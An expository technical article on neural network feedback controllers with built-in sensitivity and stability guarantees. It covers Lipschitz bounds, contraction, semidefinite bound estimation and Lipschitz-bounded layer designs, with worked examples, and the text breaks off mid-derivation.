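# Neural Network Controllers with Built-In Bounds on Sensitivity and Stability

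## Sensitivity, memory and feedback: the concepts needed

A feedback controller measures what a machine or process is doing and adjusts its inputs in response. Engineers traditionally derive the adjustment rule from equations of motion or tune it by hand. Over the past decade, they have increasingly trained neural networks to do this instead, in robotics and in nuclear fusion experiments. But a trained network can respond sharply to a tiny change in its input, and one with internal memory can carry the effects of a poor initial state for a long time. One line of research constructs networks whose sensitivity and memory have known limits, whatever weights training produces. Stating these limits exactly requires a few definitions, mostly from control theory.

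### Plant, policy and closed loop

Control engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*. One example is an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged at its base that a motor at the hinge must keep upright. Its state x consists of the rod's angle and angular velocity. The *policy*, or controller, turns measurements y into control inputs u, here the motor's torque. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes the plant in general form as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and the measurements as y(t) = h(x(t), v(t)), where v is measurement noise. The plant and policy together form the *closed loop*, in which the torque moves the rod and the rod's new state produces the next measurement.

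Ordinary supervised learning has no such feedback loop. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, whereas a policy that pushes the rod slightly too hard changes the angle it must respond to next. If its training data did not contain that angle, its next error may be larger. In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) uses the pendulum as his test case and notes that training on sampled states typically does not guarantee stability away from the samples.

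In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a learned policy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the plant is stable. Their learner fits a policy to expert demonstrations, each H steps long, without knowing the plant's equations. They construct a family of problems in which the plant is stable both without control and under the expert, and both plant and expert are smooth. Some learning algorithm reduces the error on the expert's data to order ε. But for any algorithm that returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with noise that does not depend on the state, the family contains a problem where the error on execution is at least of order 1.05^H times ε, up to a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. At H = 100, that factor is about 130. In their simulation of such a plant,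 applying no control or random inputs led to smaller errors than every learned policy they tried.

Demonstrations that spread widely enough over the state space avoid the compounding, and less regular policies can avoid it too. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies one such policy, which issues several actions at once for the plant to execute open loop, that is, without new measurements in between. Knowledge of the plant is a third way to avoid the compounding, and the most important one for built-in guarantees, because a designer who has a model can restrict the search to policies that stabilize the plant.

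### Comparing two runs of the same system

Most of the properties below compare two runs of the same system. At a given time, x and x′ are the states of the two runs, and Δx is their difference. Δu and Δy are the corresponding differences in inputs and outputs.

For a network π without memory, a *Lipschitz bound* is a number γ such that

|π(a) − π(b)| ≤ γ |a − b| for all inputs a and b.

With γ = 3, a sensor error of 0.01 shifts the control input by at most 0.03, wherever in the input space it occurs.

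If the system has memory, its output depends on past inputs too, so the comparison has to run over whole histories. Let ‖u‖ stand for the square root of the summed squares of a sequence up to some time T. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, call a system Lipschitz if

‖Δy‖ ≤ γ ‖Δu‖ + κ(x(0), x′(0)) for every T.

The number γ is then its *incremental gain*. The term κ accounts for different starting states and is zero when the two runs start from the same state.

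*Contraction* concerns the memory itself. Give two copies of a system the same inputs but different starting states; the system is contracting if

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ β αᵗ |x(0) − x′(0)|, with α at least 0 and below 1.

The rate α sets how fast the starting state loses its influence. It doesn't show whether the difference between two runs grows before it shrinks. The overshoot β allows for that growth, and it can be large even in simple systems. Suppose the difference follows Δx(t+1) = AΔx(t), where A has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0). A starting difference of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (1, 0), then (0.5, 0). It doubles in size at the first step, then halves at each later step. For α = 0.5, β has to be a little above 4 to cover every starting difference.

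*Finite-gain stability* is weaker. It looks at one run at a time, in a system whose output is zero when its state and input are zero:

‖y‖ ≤ γ ‖u‖ + κ(x(0)).

Inputs that are bounded in this summed sense give bounded outputs, but two runs need not approach each other, and small input changes may have large effects. For example, the memoryless map y = u·sin(u²) has a gain of 1 because its output is never larger in size than its input, but it has no Lipschitz bound because its slope is unbounded as u grows.

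The most general of these notions is the *incremental integral quadratic constraint*, or incremental IQC. Choose a quadratic function σ of the two differences and require

Σ σ(Δu(t), Δy(t)) ≥ −κ(x(0), x′(0)) for every T,

where the sum runs from time 0 to T. In words, some quadratic balance between input differences and output differences may never fall below an allowance for the starting states. Taking σ = γ²|Δu|² − |Δy|² gives back the incremental gain. Taking σ = Δu·Δy, the product of the two differences, gives incremental passivity: over time, output differences must on balance point the same way as the input differences that cause them. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, treat both as special cases of one family with three weight matrices. They chose this format because control theorists already have methods for certifying systems joined together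 from parts that each satisfy an IQC.

### A system small enough to check by hand

Consider the scalar system

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1u(t), y(t) = x(t).

The difference between two runs obeys Δx(t+1) = 0.8Δx(t) + 0.1Δu(t). If the inputs are equal, the second term is zero, and any initial difference in state is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. The system is therefore contracting with α = 0.8 and β = 1, and less than one per cent of the initial difference remains after 21 steps.

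To find the gain, we compare two runs that start from the same state but receive different inputs. An input difference of 1 at one moment produces output differences of 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on over the following steps. These sum to 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, which is the incremental gain. No smaller value works, because if the inputs stay 1 apart for a long time, the outputs settle 0.5 apart. Memory also affects sensitivity. If the coefficient on the old state were 0.98 instead of 0.8, the same input coefficient of 0.1 would give a gain of 5.

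### Why one equilibrium is too little

Textbook stability analysis usually tests whether the plant returns to a particular resting point, such as the upright rod. For linear systems, this is equivalent to testing whether two runs converge, because differences between solutions obey the same equation as the solutions. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, point out that this equivalence does not hold for nonlinear systems. A double pendulum conserves or loses energy, so its motion stays bounded, but it is chaotic from large initial swings. Similarly, the state of a standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations stays inside a bounded box, but two nearby trajectories within the box can separate rapidly. Checking only for boundedness would not detect this sensitivity in either system.

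Learning gives further reasons to study the difference between two runs instead of the stability of one equilibrium. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that the bias terms in a network can move the loop's equilibrium or eliminate it. With the policy u = −x + b, for example, the scalar system becomes x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.1b, which has its equilibrium at b/3. Every training step that changes b therefore moves the point whose stability has to be proved, but the difference between two runs shrinks by a factor of 0.7 at each step whatever b is.

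The other reason is generalization. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues stress in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* that training data are a sample of the conditions a policy will meet, and that real conditions may be quite different. Reference signals and loads change, for example. Contraction holds for every starting state under every input sequence, whereas a proof about one operating point does not cover such changes.

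Contraction does not determine where the trajectories go. Two contracting pendulums could converge to each other and both settle at a useless tilt; getting them upright depends on the training objective. Wang and colleagues also show by counterexample that under a weaker property, in which the distance between trajectories tends to zero without a guaranteed rate, the trajectories may not reach a common limit.

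### Linear matrix inequalities and direct parameterization

Simulation cannot check a condition on all pairs of trajectories. The usual substitute is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI), which requires a symmetric matrix to be positive definite when its entries depend linearly on unknown numbers. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if zᵀMz is positive for every nonzero vector z.

The scalar system again serves as an illustration. Suppose there is a positive number p for which

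pΔx(t+1)² ≤ pΔx(t)² − Δy(t)² + γ²Δu(t)²

holds for every Δx(t) and Δu(t). Add this up over time and the terms in p cancel except at the two ends, which leaves ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ²‖Δu‖² + pΔx(0)², a proof that the incremental gain is at most γ. Now substitute the system's equation for Δx(t+1). The inequality holds if the matrix with rows (0.36p − 1, −0.08p) and (−0.08p, γ² − 0.01p) is positive definite, and its entries are linear in the unknowns p and γ². For γ = 0.6, any p between about 3.4 and 10.5 works. For γ = 0.4 none does. The smallest γ that the test approaches is 0.5, at p = 5, which matches the gain found by summing. For larger systems p becomes a matrix and a numerical solver does the search, which is reliable because the set of solutions to an LMI is convex: the points between any two solutions are solutions too.

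Training complicates the stability condition because the system's coefficients are now unknown too. For x(t+1) = Ax(t), the condition requires a positive definite P such that P − AᵀPA is positive definite, so the unknowns A and P multiply each other. The set of stable matrices is also not convex. Manchester and colleagues show this with the matrix from the overshoot example, which has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), and its mirror image, which has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both are stable, with a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and is unstable. A training step that moves in a straight line from one stable model towards another can therefore produce an unstable model.

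A change of variables gives a stability condition that is an LMI. If the model is written as Ex(t+1) = Fx(t), so that A = E⁻¹F, it is stable when the block matrix with rows (E + Eᵀ − P, −F) and (−Fᵀ, P) is positive definite, which is an LMI in E, F and P. To train under this constraint, the optimizer would have to project the weights back onto the permitted set after each step or add a penalty that rises steeply at the set's edge. Bullo and colleagues judge this workable at moderate scale but prohibitive for the large models needed in applications.

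A *direct parameterization* removes the constraint. Training adjusts an arbitrary square matrix V, and the matrix H = VVᵀ + εI, with a small positive ε, is positive definite for every V. P, F and E are then read off the blocks of H so that the LMI holds automatically. With a single state, H has entries h₁₁, h₁₂ and h₂₂, and F = −h₁₂ and E = (h₁₁ + h₂₂)/2. Because H is positive definite, h₁₂² < h₁₁h₂₂ ≤ E², so the coefficient F/E always lies strictly between −1 and 1.

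Since the map from V to the model is smooth, standard software can differentiate the training loss through it and update V by plain gradient descent. Every update yields another stable model, even when the batch of data is bad or the loss is badly chosen, so one can stop training at any moment and keep the guarantee. Bullo and colleagues reserve the term for maps that reach every model satisfying the condition. There is some redundancy, as there are generally more free parameters than model weights. Revay and colleagues extended the idea to recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), in which a linear dynamical system is connected in feedback with activation functions.

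### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"This controller is stable" can mean that the network is insensitive (it has a small Lipschitz bound or incremental gain), that its memory is stable (the network alone is contracting), or that the closed loop of plant and policy is stable. The first two are properties of the network, and even together they do not imply the third.

A controller can have low sensitivity and stable memory and still fail to stabilize the system it controls. The simplest example is a policy that always outputs zero torque. Its Lipschitz bound is 0 and it has no memory that could become unstable, but it doesn't keep an inverted pendulum upright.

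A stable plant does not guarantee a stable loop either. With the scalar plant, the policy u = 3x gives x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), which grows without bound, while u = −3x gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), which settles faster than the plant alone. Both policies have a Lipschitz bound of 3. The loop can also be unstable when the policy has stable memory. For example, a policy with internal state s(t+1) = 0.5s(t) + y(t) and output u(t) = 1.5s(t) has an incremental gain of 3, and its state halves at each step when there is no input. The loop still has an eigenvalue of about 1.07, so it diverges.

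Here, a bound on the policy's gain does guarantee stability if it is below 2, because the plant's gain of 0.5 times the policy's gain is then below 1, as the small-gain theorem requires. This test can be very conservative. The policy u = −17x has a gain of 17, far above the limit, but the resulting loop, x(t+1) = −0.9x(t), is stable.

Stability thus depends on the policy and plant together, and a policy that stabilizes one plant can destabilize another. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that two stable linear plants can each have a linear policy that stabilizes it, yet both loops become unstable when the policies are swapped. Reversing a motor can cause the same kind of failure, because it flips the sign of the input coefficient. With the policy u = −5x, the scalar plant becomes x(t+1) = 0.3x(t), but with the sign flipped it becomes x(t+1) = 1.3x(t). Their lower bound on imitation relies on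 this kind of mismatch, with demonstrations that do not reveal which plant is the true one.

They also bound the execution error when the closed loop is stable. If the learned policy has Lipschitz bound L, and differences in the closed loop decay at rate ρ with overshoot C, then the execution error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the error on the expert's data. This holds for costs that change no faster than the state and input do. For u = −5x on the correctly wired plant, the factor is 7/0.7 = 10, however long the task runs.

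## Bounding the sensitivity of a network that is already trained

The execution-error bound of Simchowitz and colleagues contains L, the Lipschitz bound of the learned policy, and the small-gain test needs a similar number. Ordinary training produces weights but no such bound, so an engineer has to work out afterwards how sharply the network can respond to a change in its input. The smallest valid bound is the network's *Lipschitz constant*. Computing it exactly would take too long for most networks, so in practice engineers compute lower and upper bounds on it.

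A feedforward network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, where W₀ and W₁ are weight matrices and b₀ and b₁ are bias vectors. The activation function φ acts separately on each entry, or *neuron*. A common choice is relu(v) = max(v, 0), and a relu neuron is active when its input is positive. Deeper networks have more hidden layers of the same form.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

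A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches on or off, its slope is the fixed matrix W₁DW₀, where D is diagonal with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the slope matrices that occur. A network with n hidden neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activity patterns to compare.

The large number of patterns does not by itself rule out a shortcut for computing the Lipschitz constant, but a shortcut would also solve a well-known hard problem, finding the largest cut in a graph. Any connected graph with a direction on each edge defines a network with one input per edge and one neuron per node. All biases are zero, and the network's output is the sum of the neurons' outputs. A neuron's weight is +1 on edges leaving its node, −1 on edges entering it and 0 on the rest. When a set S of neurons is active, the slope is the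 sum of their weight vectors. An edge with both ends in S contributes 0 to this sum, and an edge with one end in S contributes 1 or −1, so the squared length of the slope is the number of edges between S and the other nodes. For every split of the nodes into two non-empty groups, some input activates one group and not the other. The squared Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest number of edges that any split can cut. For a triangle this is 2, so the constant is √2.

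Finding the best split is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to other ways of measuring distance. It also shows, under a standard complexity assumption, that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The constant is therefore much easier to compute for a policy with two or three measurements than for an image classifier. With a second hidden layer, even approximating the constant within a fixed factor is NP-hard, because any such approximation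 would be enough to decide whether the constant is zero, which is itself NP-hard.

Exact methods exist for small networks. *ExLipBaB* (2026) uses branch and bound for piecewise linear networks. It divides the input space into polyhedra, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and repeatedly splits the polyhedron with the largest upper bound. The constant is exact when the bounds meet. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

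### Searching for the worst pair of inputs

Any two distinct inputs a and b give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, |f(a) − f(b)|/|a − b|. Gradient ascent can be used to search for a pair that makes this ratio large. For smooth networks with a single output, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, search over single points instead, because the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm. They used this method to check formulas for common activations and confirmed that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. With relu, the gradient norm doesn't change within each linear piece, so gradient ascent on it stalls and a search over pairs works better.

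Either search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound. Dividing it by the upper bound gives the *tightness ratio*, which helps in judging the upper bound. A ratio of 0.8 means the true constant is at least 80 per cent of the upper bound. A ratio of 0.1 is harder to interpret, because either the upper bound is loose or the search missed the worst pair.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

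The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' bounds. A weight matrix W can stretch a vector by a factor of at most its *spectral norm* ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value, and relu and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs. The bound is therefore the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, which is ‖W₁‖‖W₀‖ for a network with one hidden layer.

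This takes very little computation, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls it overly pessimistic for ordinarily trained networks. The product assumes that the input difference one layer stretches most comes out in exactly the direction the next layer stretches most. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) refined the product, reducing it by up to a factor of 8, but their bounds for computer-vision networks were still extremely large.

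### Deriving the semidefinite program

The norm product also does not account for the fact that common activations never decrease. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact in a method called LipSDP.

Suppose the input of one neuron changes by Δv and its output by Δz. For relu and tanh, Δz = sΔv with some slope s between 0 and 1. Hence

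Δz(Δv − Δz) = s(1 − s)Δv² ≥ 0.

This *slope condition* is an incremental quadratic constraint on a single neuron. Biases do not appear in it because taking differences cancels them.

For a whole hidden layer, Δv = W₀Δx and Δf = W₁Δz. Give each neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and let T be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers. The weighted sum of the slope conditions is ΔzᵀT(W₀Δx − Δz) ≥ 0. Now suppose that

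γ²|Δx|² − |W₁Δz|² ≥ 2ΔzᵀT(W₀Δx − Δz) for all Δx and Δz.

For differences that come from the network, the right side is at least 0. The left side must then be at least 0 too, which gives |Δf| ≤ γ|Δx|. Collecting terms turns the supposition into a condition on the block matrix with rows

(γ²I, −W₀ᵀT) and (−TW₀, 2T − W₁ᵀW₁),

which has to be positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀMz is never negative. With the weights fixed, the entries are linear in γ² and the multipliers, so this is an LMI. Minimizing γ² subject to it is a *semidefinite program*.

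The program's bound is never looser than the norm product, because one choice of multipliers reproduces that product, as Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. With one hidden layer, that choice is λᵢ = ‖W₁‖² for every neuron. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it has to hold for every Δz, including values that no pair of inputs produces.

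### Two networks worked by hand

The function f(x) = relu(x+1) − relu(x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = −1 and x = 0 and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are the column W₀ = (1, 1) and the row W₁ = (1, −1). Both have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

For LipSDP, try λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and γ² = 1. The matrix has rows (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), and its quadratic form is

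(Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore certifies a bound of 1, the true value. The slope of f is s₁ − s₂, which cannot exceed 1 when both slopes lie between 0 and 1. The norm product would also have to cover activations that fall as their input rises, with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, and for those the answer really is 2. The inputs −1 and 0 give a lower bound of 1, so the tightness ratio is 1 for LipSDP and 0.5 for the norm product.

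The function f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is again 1. W₀ is the column (1, −1) and W₁ is still (1, −1), so the norm product is 2. This time LipSDP does no better. Substituting Δx = 1, Δz₁ = 1 and Δz₂ = −1 into its quadratic form cancels every multiplier and leaves γ² − 4, so no choice of multipliers can certify a bound below 2.

These differences correspond to both neurons having slope 1 at once. That never happens in this network, because the first neuron is active only for positive x and the second only for negative x. It does happen in relu(x+1) − relu(1−x), which has the same weights but different biases and equals 2x between −1 and 1. LipSDP's matrix contains no biases, so its bound must hold for both networks, and the smallest bound that does is 2.

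Kuang and colleagues construct networks with d hidden neurons in which changing only the biases moves the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to a value proportional to d. Any method that ignores biases has to return the largest of these values, and in a deep network the excess can multiply from layer to layer. Their simplest example of a loose norm product is two neurons in sequence, relu(−1000·relu(1000x)), which is zero for every x even though the product is a million. LipSDP also gives a million, because its slope condition allows both neurons to have slope 1 at once.

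The second example shows why the comparison in the 2019 experiments does not establish how close LipSDP came to the true constant. Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, here |W₁W₀|, which they treated as a lower bound on the true constant. The two numbers were close on networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. But in the example |W₁W₀| = 2, although the true constant is 1. This norm describes a network whose neurons all have slope 1. The slope condition permits those slopes, so LipSDP cannot return less than this norm, but the real network may never reach them.

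The original paper also contained an error. Its most accurate variant added multipliers that coupled pairs of neurons, assuming that the slope condition also holds for differences between neurons. In relu(x+1) − relu(x), both neurons receive the same input change, so this assumption would force their outputs to change equally and give a false Lipschitz bound of 0. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the mistake using a similar pair of tanh neurons that approximates a cosine. The pair's Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the coupled program accepted arbitrarily small bounds. The correct theorem has one non-negative multiplier per neuron, as in the derivation above.

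### The cost for larger networks

In the 2019 experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues needed about 5 seconds to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and about 12 minutes, or 140 times as long, for one with 3,000. Using one multiplier for the whole layer reduced the 12 minutes to 8 but gave a somewhat looser bound. They also bounded a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in 12 minutes, but only by cutting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the norm product.

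In a deep network, LipSDP's matrix has a block for each layer, and only neighbouring layers share non-zero entries. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to split the large constraint into smaller ones, which makes the problem faster to solve without losing any accuracy.

Compositional methods go through the network one layer at a time, so their cost grows linearly with depth. Suppose M is a positive definite matrix for which |Δx|² ≥ ΔzᵀMΔz holds at the output of one layer. If the next layer has weights W and multipliers T, the slope condition gives the same kind of inequality at its output, with M replaced by

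2T − TWM⁻¹WᵀT.

The recursion starts from M = I at the input. The bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where M is now the final matrix from the recursion and W is the last weight matrix. Any positive multipliers that keep M positive definite at every step give a valid bound, even if it isn't the tightest one.

Syed and Hu use this freedom to replace the solver with explicit formulas for T. On an MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, the earlier explicit method, ECLipsE-Fast, gave a bound of 18.79, and their best formula gave 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers, ECLipsE-Fast gave 74.57, and another of their formulas gave 67.64. No formula was best on every network, and a scaling factor that improved the bounds for the MNIST networks worsened them for the deep ones. They recommend computing several bounds and keeping the smallest, which is safe because each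 is valid.

Kuang and colleagues achieved a good part of the improvement without semidefinite constraints. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the norm product. For a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, the norm product was 26.78 before rescaling. Searching for the best rescaling reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while a compositional semidefinite method reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved slightly more than half the reduction in about a tenth of the time. The original product was only 1.5 times the semidefinite bound, so the very large factors reported for other networks do not hold for every network.

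All these methods analyse the weights of a trained network, so they have to be run again whenever the network changes. Layers that satisfy the matrix condition by construction don't need this repeated analysis.

### Global and local bounds

The bounds so far are *global*, meaning they hold for any two inputs. A *local* bound holds only for pairs of inputs inside a given region, such as a ball of measurements around an operating point. It can be much smaller, because many neurons cannot reach their full range of slopes in that region.

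Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute local bounds layer by layer. They first run the centre of the ball through the network, which gives each neuron's input at that point. A bound on how strongly the neuron's input depends on the network's input, multiplied by the ball's radius, then gives an interval around this value. The smallest and largest slopes of the activation on the interval, α and β, replace 0 and 1 in the slope condition, which becomes

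(Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0.

For example, a tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2 has slopes between about 0.07 and 0.42. The tighter conditions give a tighter bound for the current layer, which in turn gives narrower intervals for the next.

Biases now matter because they help determine the intervals. For relu(x) − relu(−x) on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the first neuron's slope is 1 and the second's is 0, so the local bound is 1. On any interval with 0 in its interior, both slopes can again lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bound returns to 2.

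Xu and Sivaranjani report that their bounds approach the network's slope at the centre of the input ball as the ball shrinks. In a controller, a bound over a small region is useful only if the closed loop stays inside that region, which must be proved separately. A global bound doesn't require this proof, but it must also cover measurements the plant may never produce.

### Rounding errors

All of these proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Rounding is a particular problem for a semidefinite solver, because the smallest γ² lies on the edge of the permitted set. In the first worked example, γ² = 1 makes the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix exactly 0. If the solver returns γ² = 0.99999999 instead, the matrix condition fails and the claimed bound is false.

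One remedy is to accept a slightly looser bound. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.01 and γ² = 1.02, the bound rises only from 1 to 1.01, and the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.007, far larger than ordinary rounding errors. For a strict proof, one can check the matrix using exact fractions or interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for every number.

Xu and Sivaranjani check the matrix condition after solving for each layer. If it fails, they switch to a method that gives a looser bound, using an explicit formula that needs no solver as a last resort. They also cap the multipliers, because the multiplier for a neuron with a fixed slope otherwise has no upper limit and the solver may return an enormous value.

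Norm products have a similar weakness because power iteration, the usual algorithm for spectral norms, approaches the norm from below and underestimates it if stopped early. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is a safe substitute because it is never below the spectral norm, though it is usually larger.

A correct certificate describes the network in real arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds its results and so computes a slightly different function. For example, relu(x+1) − relu(x) has a certified sensitivity bound of 1, which the same function computed in 32-bit arithmetic can exceed. At x = 2⁻²⁴, the sum x + 1 rounds down to 1 and the output is 1 − 2⁻²⁴. At the next representable input, which is larger by 2⁻⁴⁷, the sum rounds up and the output is 1. The output changes by 2²³ (about 8 million) times as much as the input.

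The jump itself is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If interval arithmetic shows that the computed output is always within ε of the exact one, a correct statement for the deployed network is

|π(a) − π(b)| ≤ γ|a − b| + 2ε.

Such an error rarely matters for a motor torque, but it can change a classifier's decision when two scores are almost equal. In a contracting closed loop, the error acts like a small persistent disturbance, so two runs may converge only to within a small distance of each other.

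## Feedforward layers that carry their own bound

Direct parameterization, which keeps linear models stable during training, can also bound the sensitivity of a feedforward network. In each layer, a fixed formula turns a free matrix V into a weight matrix W that gives the layer a Lipschitz bound of 1. This works for any V, so the bound holds after every training step. A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz, so the whole network has the same bound at any depth.

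Evaluating the formula at each step makes training slower. Brau and colleagues note that one can usually store W after training, so the network then runs as fast as an ordinary one.

### From a free matrix to a bounded one

*Spectral normalization* is the simplest such formula:

W = V/‖V‖.

The largest singular value of W is 1, so W cannot lengthen any vector. Implementations usually estimate ‖V‖ by power iteration, which needs only a few multiplications by V and its transpose. Unfortunately, dividing by ‖V‖ shrinks all the other singular values by the same factor. Take V with rows (2, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose singular values are about 2.08 and 0.96. After normalization they are 1 and 0.46, so an input difference in the weaker direction loses more than half its length. These losses multiply over many layers, and the network's true Lipschitz constant can end up far below the certified bound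 of 1.

The *almost-orthogonal layer* (AOL) gives each column of V its own scaling factor. Its weight is W = VD, where D is diagonal with

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |VᵀV|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

For the same V, the matrix VᵀV has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1.25), whose entries sum to 5 and 2.25. Dividing the columns of V by the square roots of these sums, √5 and 1.5, gives W the rows (0.89, 0.33) and (0, 0.67), with singular values 1 and 0.60. The bound holds in general because, with G = VᵀV and z = Dx, |Wx|² is the sum of all the terms Gᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ. Each product zᵢzⱼ is at most (zᵢ² + zⱼ²)/2 in absolute value, so the sum is at most Σᵢ zᵢ² Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ|, which equals |x|² by the choice of D.

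AOL needs one matrix product and no inverse. If the columns of V are perpendicular, the off-diagonal entries of G are zero and W preserves every length. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) cites experiments in which training tended to move the weights towards this case.

An *orthogonal layer* preserves every length from the start. One way to construct it is the Cayley transform, which first forms S = V − Vᵀ, so that Sᵀ = −S, and then computes

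W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹.

With the same V, S has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The factor I − S has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the inverse of I + S has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). Their product W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). W is a rotation by about 53 degrees, so both its singular values are 1.

The inverse of I + S always exists, because zᵀSz = 0 for every z and so zᵀ(I + S)z = |z|². Since (I − S)ᵀ = I + S and the two factors of W commute, WᵀW = I. Luo and colleagues point out that the transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, which in the plane rules out half-turns and mirror reflections.

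Inverting a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its width. For convolutional layers, the usual method takes Fourier transforms and inverts one small matrix per frequency. The network can store the inverses after training, but it still has to compute the Fourier transforms every time it runs.

### Residual layers

All three formulas bound the weight matrix alone and leave the activation to be bounded separately. As LipSDP showed for trained networks, considering the two together gives tighter bounds. A *residual layer*, which adds a correction to its own input, can do this by construction:

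f(x) = x − 2VT⁻¹φ(Vᵀx + b).

Here V can be any matrix, and T is a positive diagonal matrix for which T − VᵀV is positive semidefinite. Setting T = ‖V‖²I gives the convex potential layer (CPL). The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) avoids computing a norm by setting T from row sums like those in AOL, with extra trainable weights.

For two inputs, let Δv = VᵀΔx and let Δz be the difference in the activations' outputs. Expanding the square gives

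|Δf|² = |Δx|² − 4ΔzᵀT⁻¹Δv + 4ΔzᵀT⁻¹VᵀVT⁻¹Δz ≤ |Δx|² − 4ΔzᵀT⁻¹(Δv − Δz).

The last term is a weighted sum of slope conditions, which are never negative, so |Δf| ≤ |Δx|. With one neuron, V = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2relu(x) = −|x|, whose slope has size 1 on both sides of zero. A residual layer's input and output must have the same width, so a network that changes width also needs other layers.

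### The sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, drop the residual term and place the activation between two matrices:

f(x) = √2AᵀΨφ(√2Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Ψ is diagonal with positive entries e^dᵢ, where the dᵢ are free. The combined matrix [A B] is *semi-orthogonal*, which means that its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, or AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. An extended Cayley transform produces it from two free matrices X and Y:

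Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

In the scalar case with X = 0 and Y = −0.5, Z is 0.25. This gives A = 0.6 and B = 0.8, which satisfy A² + B² = 1. The steepest slope of this one-neuron layer is 2AB = 0.96.

The proof that the layer is 1-Lipschitz takes only a few lines. Let w = ΨΔz. The slope conditions, weighted by the squared entries of Ψ, become |w|² ≤ √2wᵀBΔx. The output difference is √2Aᵀw, and AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, so

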